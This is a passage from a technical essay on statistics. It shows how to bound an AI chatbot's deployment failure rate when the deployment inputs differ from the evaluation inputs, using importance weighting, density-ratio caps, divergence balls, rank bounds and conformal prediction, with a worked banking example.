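In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) gives the same formula for surveys, with 2 in place of 1.96. Meng points out that a small sample offers some protection, since coverage stays above 50% as long as the gap is less than two standard errors. In the bank's case, coverage falls to 50% at about 750 tests. If the gap were 0.1 points, that would take about 75,000 tests. The smaller test's interval includes the deployment rate more often only because it is wider, so the test is no better as evidence about deployment.

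The exact binomial interval extends further upwards, so it takes more tests before it usually misses 3%. It contains 3% in about 78% of evaluations with 500 tests and about a fifth of those with 2,000. A one-sided upper bound on R(Q) remains a valid bound on R(P) if the model fails no more often in deployment than in the evaluation. Here it fails more often, and the approximate 95% upper bound from 500 tests is above 3% only about half the time.

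### Three changes and their effects

How much of an evaluation remains usable depends on what changed. The table compares an interval for one chatbot's failure rate with an interval for ψ, the odds ratio between two chatbots that answered the same questions.

| What changes | Example | Interval for the odds ratio ψ | Interval for one failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item difficulties, with the Rasch model still correct | Customers ask harder questions | Still valid | Not valid |
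| The mix of inputs | Disputed payments go from one question in seven to two in seven | Valid only if ψ is the same for every kind of question | Not valid overall, but still valid for each kind of question |
| The chance of failure on the same input | A new document search raises the failure rate on a question from 1% to 5% | Valid only if both chatbots' odds change by the same factor | Not valid, even for one kind of question |

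Item difficulty is a nuisance parameter for ψ, so when only the difficulties change, they still cancel from the interval for ψ. But difficulty also helps determine each chatbot's failure rate. If ψ is 2 and the new questions double both chatbots' odds of failure, B's failure rate goes from 1% to 2% and A's from 2% to 3.9%. With Student's t, by contrast, the nuisance parameter is the standard deviation, which is not part of the target. If the bank's batches vary more in deployment but have the same mean, the interval for the mean is still correct.

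An analyst who knows the new mix can reweight the two failure rates to match it, provided the questions within each kind have not changed. If customers start to dispute foreign payments instead of domestic ones, for example, the 8% may no longer be right.

Reweighting does not help when the chatbot's chance of failing on the same input changes, because the evaluator never observed the chatbot under the new conditions. The old interval remains valid for the old configuration.

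### How far the failure rate can move

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. If each draw from the evaluation and deployment distributions consists of a question and whether the chatbot failed on it, then "the chatbot fails" is one such event, so the failure rate can change by at most the total variation distance between these distributions.

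In the bank's example, the share of disputed payments rises by one seventh, or 14.3 percentage points, which is the distance. The bound therefore allows any deployment failure rate up to 16.3%, although the true rate is 3%. If only the mix of inputs changes, we can tighten the bound by multiplying the distance by the difference between the highest and lowest chances of failure on any input. Here that difference is 7 points, and one seventh of it is 1 point, which equals the actual change in the failure rate. But an evaluator who cannot rule out inputs on which the chatbot always fails has to use a difference of up to 100 points, and at 100 points the bound is the same as the original.

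If the chances of failure change as well, the bound has two parts:

|R(P) − R(Q)| ≤ (total variation distance between the inputs) + (average change in the chance of failure on an input).

The average can be over the evaluation inputs or the deployment inputs, whichever is smaller. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a bound of this form for classifiers in *A theory of learning from different domains*, with twice the distance in the first part. The distance doesn't need to be doubled here, because a chance of failure lies between 0 and 1.

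They also explain that the bound has limited practical use because no one can estimate the total variation distance accurately from finite samples without restricting the distributions. For example, almost every long free-text prompt is unique, so two samples from the same source share hardly any prompts, and a direct comparison would put the distance near its maximum even if nothing had changed.

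One way to bound the error rate in deployment is to train a second classifier to tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs. The better this classifier does, the larger the measured difference between the two sets, on a scale from 0 to 2. The bound adds half of this difference to the error rate in evaluation. If the second classifier is right 80% of the time on each set, the difference is at least 1.2, so the bound allows the error rate to rise by at least 60 percentage points. The bound also adds the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the kind under study achieves on the two distributions, which can't be calculated without labelled outcomes from deployment.

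### What no method can guarantee

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a limit of this sort for means, even without distribution shift. Suppose the bank wants a confidence interval for the average cost of a conversation with its chatbot, and 1,000 test conversations cost £2 on average. If one conversation in 100,000 leads to a loss of £10 million, the true average is about £102. But 99% of tests with 1,000 conversations will contain no such loss. Making the loss rarer and larger can move the mean by any amount while making the change harder to detect.

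*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that if a method covers the mean with probability at least 95% for every distribution in such a family, then its confidence set contains each real number with probability at least 95%, whatever the true distribution is. A method that always gives an interval of finite length therefore has no guaranteed coverage at all.

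Failure rates avoid this problem because each outcome is 0 or 1, so a rare event cannot move the mean far. In *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, Romano and Wolf (2000) construct an interval for the mean of any outcomes between 0 and 1, with guaranteed coverage at every sample size. In large samples it is about as short as the usual normal interval. They also show that normal intervals and bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, still have no such guarantee. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, about 90% of tests with 1,000 prompts contain no failures. Every resample of such a test also contains no failures, so the bootstrap interval, like the Wald interval, contains only zero.

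The impossibility returns under distribution shift, even for failure rates. If the evaluator assumes no link between P and Q, the failure rate r in deployment could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the distribution of the evaluation data. A method with 95% coverage in all these cases must include each possible value of r in its interval with probability at least 95%, so the interval's average length must be at least 95 percentage points. An evaluator could do equally well without data by reporting "0 to 100%" 95% of the time and an empty interval otherwise.

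Even an evaluator who knows the full distribution of inputs and correct labels in the evaluation, and the distribution of inputs in deployment, needs further assumptions to determine a classifier's accuracy in deployment. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, for an arbitrary classifier, these assumptions must fix how the correct labels depend on the inputs in deployment.

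A simplified version of their example concerns a fraud detector that flags every large payment. In the evaluation, 10% of payments are fraudulent. Large payments make up 80% of the fraudulent ones and 20% of the honest ones, so the detector is wrong 20% of the time. In deployment, half of all payments are large, compared with 26% in the evaluation. Two explanations fit the evaluator's data equally well. If fraud has become more common, but fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before, the error rate is still 20%. If customers are making more large payments, but the chance of fraud in a payment of a given size has not changed, the error rate is 36%, because most large payments are honest.

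*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines when a program can learn from one distribution and perform well on another. In one example, the training inputs lie at odd-numbered points on a line and the deployment inputs lie at the even-numbered points between them. Every training input has the label 0 and every deployment input has the label 1. The same rule links inputs to labels in both settings, so the covariate shift assumption holds, and a classifier that splits the line at a single point can barely separate the two sets of inputs. Yet the best such classifier on the training data is wrong on nearly all the deployment inputs.

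The same problem arises with chatbots. If no exact prompt occurs in both settings, the covariate shift assumption is vacuously true. An evaluator must also assume that similar prompts have similar chances of failure, and must decide what counts as similar. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* reaches a related conclusion, that guarantees for learning under covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge of the task or prohibitively large training samples.

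These are worst-case results, and *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* acknowledges that learning from one distribution for use on another clearly works in practice. Garg and colleagues also proposed an estimator that often does well. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of evaluation inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. The predicted error rate is then the share of deployment inputs below the same threshold. Across a range of image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the estimate has no guaranteed coverage, and Garg and colleagues proved that the method must fail for some shifts.

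### Large samples that are not random

Sometimes the evaluation inputs are real ones, but not a random selection of them. Suppose that the bank's customers will ask a million questions in a year, and that the evaluator can see only the 10,000 asked by customers who agreed to share their conversations. Meng derived an exact formula for the error in such a case:

observed rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

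Here f is the share of the population that the evaluator sees, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, in this case failure, across the population. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being in the sample and failure. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it requires correct records of the outcomes but no assumptions about probability. It treats each outcome as fixed, so it does not account for later changes in the chatbot.

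If the shared conversations have a failure rate of 2% and the whole million have a rate of 3%, ρ is only −0.006. A random sample of 291 conversations would typically be as accurate as these 10,000, even though a correlation this small would seem negligible in most research. Meng calls the size of that random sample the effective sample size. It is approximately σ² divided by the squared error, or 0.0291/0.0001 here. An interval from the 10,000 conversations extends 0.27 percentage points either side of the observed rate, whereas one from 291 random conversations would extend about 2 points.

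We cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains nobody who was left out. Meng could estimate it for polls before the 2016 US presidential election because the result was known afterwards. In a large online survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are as accurate as answers from about 400 people chosen at random. The usual margin of error is 0.06 percentage points for 2.3 million answers and 5 points for 400, so Meng warns that more data can make us more confident in a wrong estimate.

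In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues measured the same effect by comparing three surveys of American adults from January to May 2021 with official vaccination figures. The surveys asked whether respondents had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Delphi–Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, but by May the survey overestimated uptake by 17 points, and its effective sample size was below 10. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high.

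For the third survey, Axios and Ipsos collected only about 1,000 responses per wave but took more care to recruit a representative sample. The survey's error was 4.2 points, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

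## Bounds for a known or limited change in the inputs

Weaker assumptions about how the deployment distribution P relates to the evaluation distribution Q give wider intervals. The evaluator may know the mix of inputs in P exactly, or may be willing to assume only that the shift from Q to P stays below some limit.

### Reweighting the tested inputs

The density ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more common an input x is in deployment than in the evaluation. Under covariate shift, an evaluator who knows this ratio can estimate the deployment rate from the original tests, because

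R(P) = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) w(x) h(x),

and the last expression is an average over the evaluation distribution. The estimate from n tests is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the model failed the i-th test and 0 if it passed. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

In the bank's case, disputed payments go from one question in seven to two in seven, so their density ratio is 2, and the ratio for balances is 5/6. Suppose the bank ran 2,100 tests, with 24 failures on 300 disputed payments and 18 failures on 1,800 balances. The unweighted failure rate is 42/2,100, or 2%. The weighted rate, which estimates the failure rate in deployment, is (2 × 24 + 5/6 × 18)/2,100, or 3%.

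*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low failure rates of language models, uses the standard interval for a weighted estimate, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side. The standard error is calculated from the weighted outcomes. For the bank, this gives an interval of 2.0% to 4.0%. The paper's evaluators know the density ratio exactly because they choose Q themselves, to see more failures.

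*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's responses. It samples from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate's variance is large when a few failures carry most of the weight, and the sample can miss kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces. The paper therefore uses the weighted estimate only to check another estimate.

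Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is meant to be the number of tests drawn directly from P that would be equally informative. For the bank it is 1,800 out of 2,100. Unlike Meng's measure of the same name, it reflects only random variation and not bias.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, derive this formula and show how many approximations it requires. It depends only on the weights, although the same weights can work well for one outcome and badly for another. The bank's tests actually give only about as much precision as 1,200 direct ones, because most failures are on disputed payments, which have the larger weight. The formula always gives a value between 1 and n, so it cannot reveal when an estimate has infinite variance. The paper also gives an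 example with no shift, where every weight is 1 and the formula gives n, but the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer, so a large effective sample size does not guarantee a precise estimate of a rare failure rate.

A known density ratio also allows an exact interval, whereas the standard one is only approximate. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, keep each test with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest density ratio, and discard the rest. The remaining tests are independent draws from P, so the Clopper–Pearson method applies to them. On average, this keeps n/b tests. The bank would keep all 300 disputed payments and about 750 of the 1,800 balances. If 31 of these 1,050 tests are failures, the exact interval runs from about 2.0% to 4.2%. Because the selection is random, two analysts may get different intervals from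 the same data.

### Estimated ratios, and what reweighting cannot fix

The evaluator usually has to estimate the density ratio from unlabelled inputs, for example by training a classifier on equal numbers of evaluation and deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the evaluation, the estimated ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much existing work assumes the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly.

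Park and colleagues tested how much errors in the ratio matter. Their image classifier outputs a set of possible labels and fails when the set omits the correct one. They calibrated it on a mixture of six image styles and applied it to one style at a time, aiming for a failure rate of at most 10%. With no correction for the shift, it failed on 14.2% of sketches and 36.3% of infographics. Treating estimated ratios as exact lowered these rates to 10.5% and 10.7%, still slightly above the target.

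The full method calculates a confidence interval for each ratio. It then uses the upper limit for every failure and the lower limit for every success, which is the least favourable combination. This lowered the failure rate to 7.8% for both styles. The average set for a sketch grew from 26 to 40 of the 345 labels.

The estimated ratios can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reweighted two samples of census data to match a population with a different age profile. The effective sample sizes were 75% and 79% of the originals. But across 818 features, the largest difference between sample and target was still 0.16 standard deviations for one sample (down from 0.56) and 0.19 for the other (down from 0.54).

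Even exact ratios are not enough if deployment contains inputs that the evaluation could not have included. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives the example of a medical model tested only in an emergency department. Reweighting those patients cannot show how the model would perform in intensive care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department. If such inputs make up 5% of deployment, the true failure rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the weighted estimate. The only warning sign is that the exact ratios average about 0.95 in the evaluation instead of 1, and the common practice of rescaling the weights to average 1 removes it.

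The density ratios give no sign of conditional shift, because it leaves them unchanged. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models that grade other models' answers, treats the two conditions as separate hypotheses. It does not infer conditional shift from one failed attempt at reweighting, because errors in the estimated weights may have caused the failure.

### Classes of input and no observed failures

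When a model passes every test, the usual weighted interval shrinks to zero, as the Wald interval does. Reliability engineers faced this case with nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when its temperature, pressure or neutron flux leaves the safe range. For the computer-based system at Sizewell B, a British power station, engineers simulated 5,000 incidents to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000.

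The international standard IEC 61508 gives the assumptions behind such claims:

- The tests have the same distribution as the incidents in operation.
- The test runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
- The testers can detect any failure that occurs.
- There are more than 100 tests.
- No test fails.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, drop the first assumption and keep the other four. They divide the incidents into classes. Class i receives nᵢ of the N tests, makes up a share pᵢ of the incidents in operation, and has an unknown failure probability qᵢ. The chance of passing every test is

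(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × …, which is at most exp(−Σ nᵢqᵢ).

A 95% bound can rule out any combination of failure probabilities under which a clean test would have a chance below 5%. All the remaining combinations satisfy

Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.00.

The left-hand side is the expected number of failures in the whole test. The failure rate in operation is Σ pᵢqᵢ, which is the same as Σ (pᵢ/nᵢ) × nᵢqᵢ. For a fixed number of expected failures, this sum is largest when they all fall in the class with the highest pᵢ/nᵢ. The bound is therefore

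3.00 × max(pᵢ/nᵢ) = (3.00/N) × max(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ),

where p̂ᵢ = nᵢ/N is the class's share of the tests. The first factor, 3.00/N, is the familiar bound for a clean test without a shift. The second is the largest ratio of operational to test frequency, and it is the same at every confidence level.

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate this with 3,000 clean tests in five classes. They move 10 percentage points of use from the most common class to the rarest.

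| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of use after the shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.8 |

The shift raises the bound from 0.1% to 5.1% under the simple formula, a factor of 51. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because the exponential approximation in the simple formula is loose for a class with only six tests. Six tests without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 39.3% in class 3, and that class makes up 10.2% of inputs after the shift, so the bound is 10.2% of 39.3%. Under the simple formula, the 3,000 tests now give the same bound as about 59 tests with the right mix.

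Adding 300 tests of class 3, a 10% increase in the total number of tests, returns the bound for this shift to 0.1%. With those tests added, the worst case is that the 10 points go to class 1 instead, raising its share of use from 7.8% to 17.8%. The bound would then be 0.23% by the paper's formula, although its table gives 0.22%. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.1% whichever class the extra use goes to.

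If nothing is known about the mix of classes in operation, any one class could make up all of the use. By the same formula, each class then needs about 2,996 tests without a failure for a bound of 0.1%, or 14,980 in total for five classes. This bound still depends on a link between P and Q, which the earlier result showed is necessary for a useful interval. The link here is the assumption that every input in operation belongs to a tested class and that each class has the same failure probability in operation as in the test.

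These conditions are easier to meet for a reactor than for a chatbot. The protection system restarts from the same state after each test, which makes independence plausible, and engineers can easily tell whether it shut down the reactor. A chatbot's grader makes mistakes, and its users can change what they ask within a class such as "disputed payments". Nuclear engineers also correct the software and restart the tests after any failure, so their final test run has no failures, whereas most AI evaluations do. An evaluator who has seen failures but knows the share of each class can use the exact method of Park and colleagues instead.

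A system's failure probability may also change when it is updated. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) assume that self-driving vehicles have a constant failure probability, which requires that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. They think this is plausible for a few vehicles doing a fixed task in a mine or factory. For consumer cars with frequent software upgrades, they expect it to hold only for short periods between upgrades. If the developer can show that an upgrade did not make the vehicle less safe, the evidence from before the upgrade is still usable and is conservative.

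### A cap on the density ratio

An evaluator who cannot say which inputs will become more common may still be willing to assume that none will become more than b times as common. Then w(x) is at most b for every input, and

R(P) = Σ Q(x) w(x) h(x) ≤ b × R(Q).

Multiplying the upper confidence limit for R(Q) by b gives a valid upper limit for R(P). With 3,000 failure-free tests and a cap of b = 2, the upper limit for R(P) is 0.2%. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound has the same factor, but this method doesn't require defining classes or knowing their shares. It also works when the test contains failures.

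The bound has to cover the worst shift that the cap permits. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, show that this shift gives the highest permitted ratio to the riskiest inputs and the lowest to the safest. For the bank, a cap of 2 turns the evaluation rate of 2% into a bound of 4%, although the true rate in deployment is 3%. The rate would reach 4% only if the questions that the chatbot gets wrong doubled in frequency. Instead, questions about disputed payments doubled, and the chatbot answers 92% of those correctly.

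The bound was looser still in the image experiments. Park and colleagues included a version that uses only the cap, so it aims for a failure rate of 10%/b in the original mixture. It failed on 2.0% of sketches, where 10% was acceptable, and its average set contained 142 of the 345 labels. For clip art and infographics it listed every label, which guarantees success but gives no information about the image.

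A cap on the density ratio can also be stated as a minimum subgroup size. If deployment consists of some subgroup that makes up at least half of the evaluation inputs, no density ratio exceeds 2. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore estimate a model's average loss on the worst subgroup of a given size. Their method lets the evaluator hold part of the distribution fixed. For example, hospital doctors might order a certain blood test more or less often while the patients stay the same. Ruling out changes in the patients can lower the worst-case loss considerably.

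The cap can also cover conditional shift if it applies to each combination of input and outcome. It then allows the chance of failure on any given question to rise. If the bank's new document search raises that chance from 1% to 5%, b must be at least 5.

### A limit on the divergence

A cap has to hold for every input, including very rare ones. An alternative is to limit the shift on average. The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

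KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero when the distributions are the same. All distributions P whose divergence from Q is at most ρ form a divergence ball of radius ρ.

To derive a bound, sort the outcomes into failures and successes. Combining outcomes in this way can never increase the divergence. Writing q for R(Q) and r for R(P), any distribution in the ball therefore satisfies

r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

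The upper bound is the largest r that satisfies this inequality, and a computer can find it by trial and error. If q is 0.1% and ρ is 0.01, the bound is about 0.8%. A radius of 0.01 therefore allows the failure rate to rise about eightfold, even though it is a small shift by ordinary standards. The bank would see a shift of this size if disputed payments rose from 14.3% to 19.5% of questions.

The choice of measure matters a great deal for rare failures. The table covers one shift, in which the share of questions about disputed payments rises from one in seven to two in seven, for an evaluator who has 3,000 clean tests but knows only one fact about the shift.

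| What the evaluator knows about the shift | Upper bound on the failure rate in deployment |
|---|---|
| No density ratio exceeds 2 | 0.2% |
| The density ratios have a variance of 1/6 | 1.4% |
| The KL divergence is 0.068 | 2.8% |
| The total variation distance is 1/7 | 14.4% |

A cap on the ratio of new to old input probabilities prevents a rare group of inputs from becoming much more common, but a limit on an average measure such as the KL divergence does not. For example, making a one-in-a-thousand group of inputs 28 times as common adds only 0.068 to the KL divergence. If the chatbot fails on exactly those inputs, its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.8%.

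### A correction that does not depend on the unknown distribution

The bound on r for a divergence ball resembles a pivot in that it depends on q and ρ but on nothing else about Q. Its formula therefore turns a 95% upper limit for q into a 95% upper limit for r, whatever the inputs are and however the failures are spread among them.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, proved a more general version for prediction sets. For each input, a model scores every possible answer, with higher scores for worse answers, and the set contains all answers that score below some threshold. Without a shift, the usual threshold for 95% coverage is the score that 95% of correct answers fall below in a validation sample, with a small adjustment for sample size. Under a shift, the threshold must give the desired coverage for every distribution in the ball, and Cauchois and colleagues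 showed that this threshold is a higher percentile of the original scores. The percentile depends on the kind of divergence, the radius and the desired coverage, but not on the distribution of the scores.

For a KL radius of 0.01 and 95% coverage, the threshold is the 97.5th percentile of the scores. As with failure rates, the worst case depends only on the probabilities of scores falling above and below the threshold. An evaluator can therefore look up one correction and apply it to any model and any data, just as the same Student's t cut-offs work for every normal distribution.

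The guarantee weakens gradually if the shift is larger than assumed. If the true divergence is 0.068 instead of 0.01, sets that use the 97.5th percentile still have coverage of at least about 90%, apart from a small finite-sample error. In the earlier example with an ordinary interval for the failure rate, coverage fell towards zero as the test grew. The results differ because coverage here means the share of individual answers that fall in the sets, which is itself a success rate, rather than how often an interval contains a fixed number.

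A KL ball of finite radius around the evaluation inputs can't contain a deployment distribution that includes any input with zero probability in the evaluation, because the divergence is then infinite. For this reason, *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of ball, which allows every input to change slightly and a limited share of inputs to change completely. For images, a slight change could be a small difference in each pixel. For text, the evaluator must first decide which prompts count as close, since adding a single "not" may change a prompt's meaning substantially.

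Cauchois and colleagues avoid the gap in another way. Their proof only requires the distribution of scores to stay inside the ball, so new inputs are allowed if their scores are not too different. But when the score only records failure or success, limiting its divergence means assuming a limit on the failure rate in deployment, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out.

### Choosing the radius

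The main objection to caps and balls is that the evaluation data don't determine b or ρ, so no number of tests can show that a radius of 0.01 is large enough. The correction can be calculated without knowing the new distribution only because the evaluator's choice of radius assumes how far that distribution can be from the tested one.

One way to choose the radius is to estimate it from variation in the validation data. Cauchois and colleagues search those data for large groups of inputs on which the prediction sets do badly, then choose a radius that restores coverage in those groups. They reason that future data could shift at least as much as the differences already in the sample. This works if the deployment data are a new mixture of the same groups, but it offers no protection against a group absent from the sample. They describe the method as well motivated but heuristic.

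Past shifts between tests and use are more direct evidence. Cauchois and colleagues cite researchers who rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks using the original procedures and found that error rates rose by 50% to 100%. A cap of 1.5 on combinations of input and outcome would have been too low for most of that range. A developer with many users, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, can also measure how its traffic has changed between releases. Any such estimate is reliable only if the next shift resembles the earlier ones.

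If unlabelled inputs from deployment are available, the evaluator can use them to estimate the divergence. Gui and colleagues did this for a model that predicts wine quality, using white wines for calibration and red wines as the target. They wanted prediction intervals with 90% coverage. Intervals that ignored the shift and intervals that used estimated density ratios both had coverage below 90%. Intervals based on a KL ball had coverage well above 90% but were extremely wide.

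Their own method combines the two approaches by keeping the ball and also assuming that the true density ratio rises whenever the estimated one does. The estimates therefore only have to rank the wines correctly by how much more common each is among the reds, which is a weaker assumption than exact ratios. The method achieved 90% coverage without a large increase in width.

The other option is to report how large a shift would overturn the conclusion, instead of choosing a radius in advance. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) proposes this for statistical estimates in general. The method finds the smallest KL divergence at which an estimate changes sign, then converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) studies a similar measure, the smallest shift that raises a system's average loss to a chosen level.

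To test a safety claim, we can use the earlier bounds to find the largest shift under which the claim still holds. Suppose a developer has 3,000 clean tests and claims a failure rate below 1%. The claim holds up to a density ratio of 10, or up to a KL divergence of 0.014. The doubling of disputed payments is well within the density ratio limit but far outside the KL limit, so a developer who reported only the KL figure would make the claim look more fragile than it is under this shift.

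Both numbers are hard for a bank manager to interpret. *The s-value* also includes a version for shifts in a single variable, which is easier to understand. If the chatbot fails on at most 1% of questions about balances and 8% of questions about disputed payments, a claim that it fails on less than 4% of all questions holds as long as fewer than three in seven questions are about disputed payments. The bank can count those questions every week, although it cannot tell from the count whether the 8% has changed.

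## Intervals for a new environment drawn from many

The limit that defines a cap or a divergence ball cannot be estimated from the evaluation data. An evaluator who has measured failure rates in several environments can instead estimate the size of the shift. An environment is one setting of use, such as a customer, a language, a month or a tool configuration, and each has its own failure rate. If deployment is one more draw from the same population of environments, the spread between environments is a nuisance parameter that cancels from a pivot, much as the standard deviation does in Student's t.

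### The interval from eight environments

Suppose the company that makes the bank's chatbot has supplied it to eight banks, knows the failure rate at each, and wants to predict the rate at a ninth. Let Lₖ be the log-odds of failure at bank k, and suppose these values follow a normal distribution with mean M and standard deviation τ, both unknown. Log-odds suit this assumption better than rates do, because a normal distribution of rates near 1% would include negative rates.

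Let L̄ and S be the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds at K banks, and let L_new be the log-odds at the new one. The difference L_new − L̄ has mean zero and variance τ²(1 + 1/K). The 1 comes from the new bank's own deviation and the 1/K from the error in the average. Dividing by S removes τ, so

(L_new − L̄) / (S√(1 + 1/K))

follows Student's t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever M and τ are. Solving for L_new gives a prediction interval, which covers a future value instead of a fixed parameter.

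If the eight banks have mean log-odds of −4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.7, the interval is −4.6 ± 2.365 × 0.7 × √1.125, or −6.36 to −2.84. As failure rates, that is 0.17% to 5.5%. The ordinary t-interval for M, which describes a typical bank, is narrower, from 0.56% to 1.8%. The table uses the same mean and standard deviation but varies the number of banks.

| Number of banks | 95% interval for a typical bank | 95% interval for a new bank |
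|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 25% |
| 8 | 0.56% to 1.8% | 0.17% to 5.5% |
| 20 | 0.72% to 1.4% | 0.22% to 4.3% |
| 100 | 0.87% to 1.1% | 0.25% to 3.9% |

As the company adds banks, the interval for a typical bank's failure rate shrinks towards a point, but the interval for a new bank's rate settles at about 0.25% to 3.8% because the true rates vary that much between banks.

The number of draws depends on what will change. Ten thousand conversations at eight banks count as eight draws for predicting the failure rate at a ninth. If the company signs up hundreds of similar banks at once, their average failure rate will be close to the population average, about 1.3% here, and much easier to predict than the rate at any one bank. But a software update that reaches every customer on the same day is a single draw, however many customers there are, so the relevant sample is past updates.

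### Noise in the measured rates

In practice the company only has measured rates. If a bank has 10 failures in 1,000 tests, the sampling variance of its log-odds is about 1/10 + 1/990, or 0.10. The observed variance between banks, 0.49, includes this sampling variance. The interval from 0.17% to 5.5% therefore describes the rate the company would measure in 1,000 tests at the ninth bank.

To separate noise from real differences, one can use a formula from Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, who predict what a laboratory will find when it repeats a published experiment. Their t-based interval is

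forecast ± t × √(τ̂² + SE² + v),

where τ̂² is the estimated variance between true effects, SE is the standard error of the forecast, and v is the sampling variance of the new measurement. For the banks, τ̂² is 0.49 − 0.10 = 0.39. Leaving out v gives an interval for the ninth bank's true failure rate, from 0.21% to 4.7%. This version is only approximate, because the noise and the real spread no longer cancel as one unknown factor.

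With 200 tests per bank, a failure rate of 1% produces about two failures, and the sampling variance of the log-odds is about 0.5. This is as large as the whole observed variance, so the company could not tell whether the banks differ. A bank with no failures has an observed log-odds of minus infinity. When failures are rare, the company needs a model that treats each bank's failure count as binomial.

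### A bound from ranks

The normal assumption is unnecessary if there are enough environments. Suppose the company has measured failure rates at 19 banks, and the rates at those 19 and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Each bank is then equally likely to have the highest rate, so the chance that the twentieth has a higher rate than the other 19 is 1 in 20, or less if ties are possible. The highest of the 19 rates is therefore a 95% upper bound for the next.

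The pivot is the new bank's rank, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20 for any continuous distribution of failure rates. If the measurements are noisy, the same argument applies to the measured rate at the new bank, provided that the company tests every bank in the same way.

Without the normal assumption, the highest of the eight rates is only an 89% upper bound, whereas the normal model gives a 95% upper bound of 3.9% from the same eight banks. Using ranks alone, a 99% upper bound requires 99 environments, and a two-sided 95% interval requires 39.

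The 5% risk is also an average over all the sets of 19 banks the company might have measured. In about 14% of those sets, more than a tenth of future banks would be worse than the worst one measured.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, applies the rank argument to a model's prediction errors. Suppose the company uses a formula fitted to other banks to predict each bank's log-odds of failure from its share of questions about disputed payments. It then records the size of the error at 19 further banks. The error at the next bank will be larger than all 19 with probability at most 1 in 20. The prediction plus or minus the largest of the 19 errors is therefore a 95% interval even if the formula is poor, although a better formula makes the interval shorter.

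With n recorded errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the half-width is the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no errors are tied, exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

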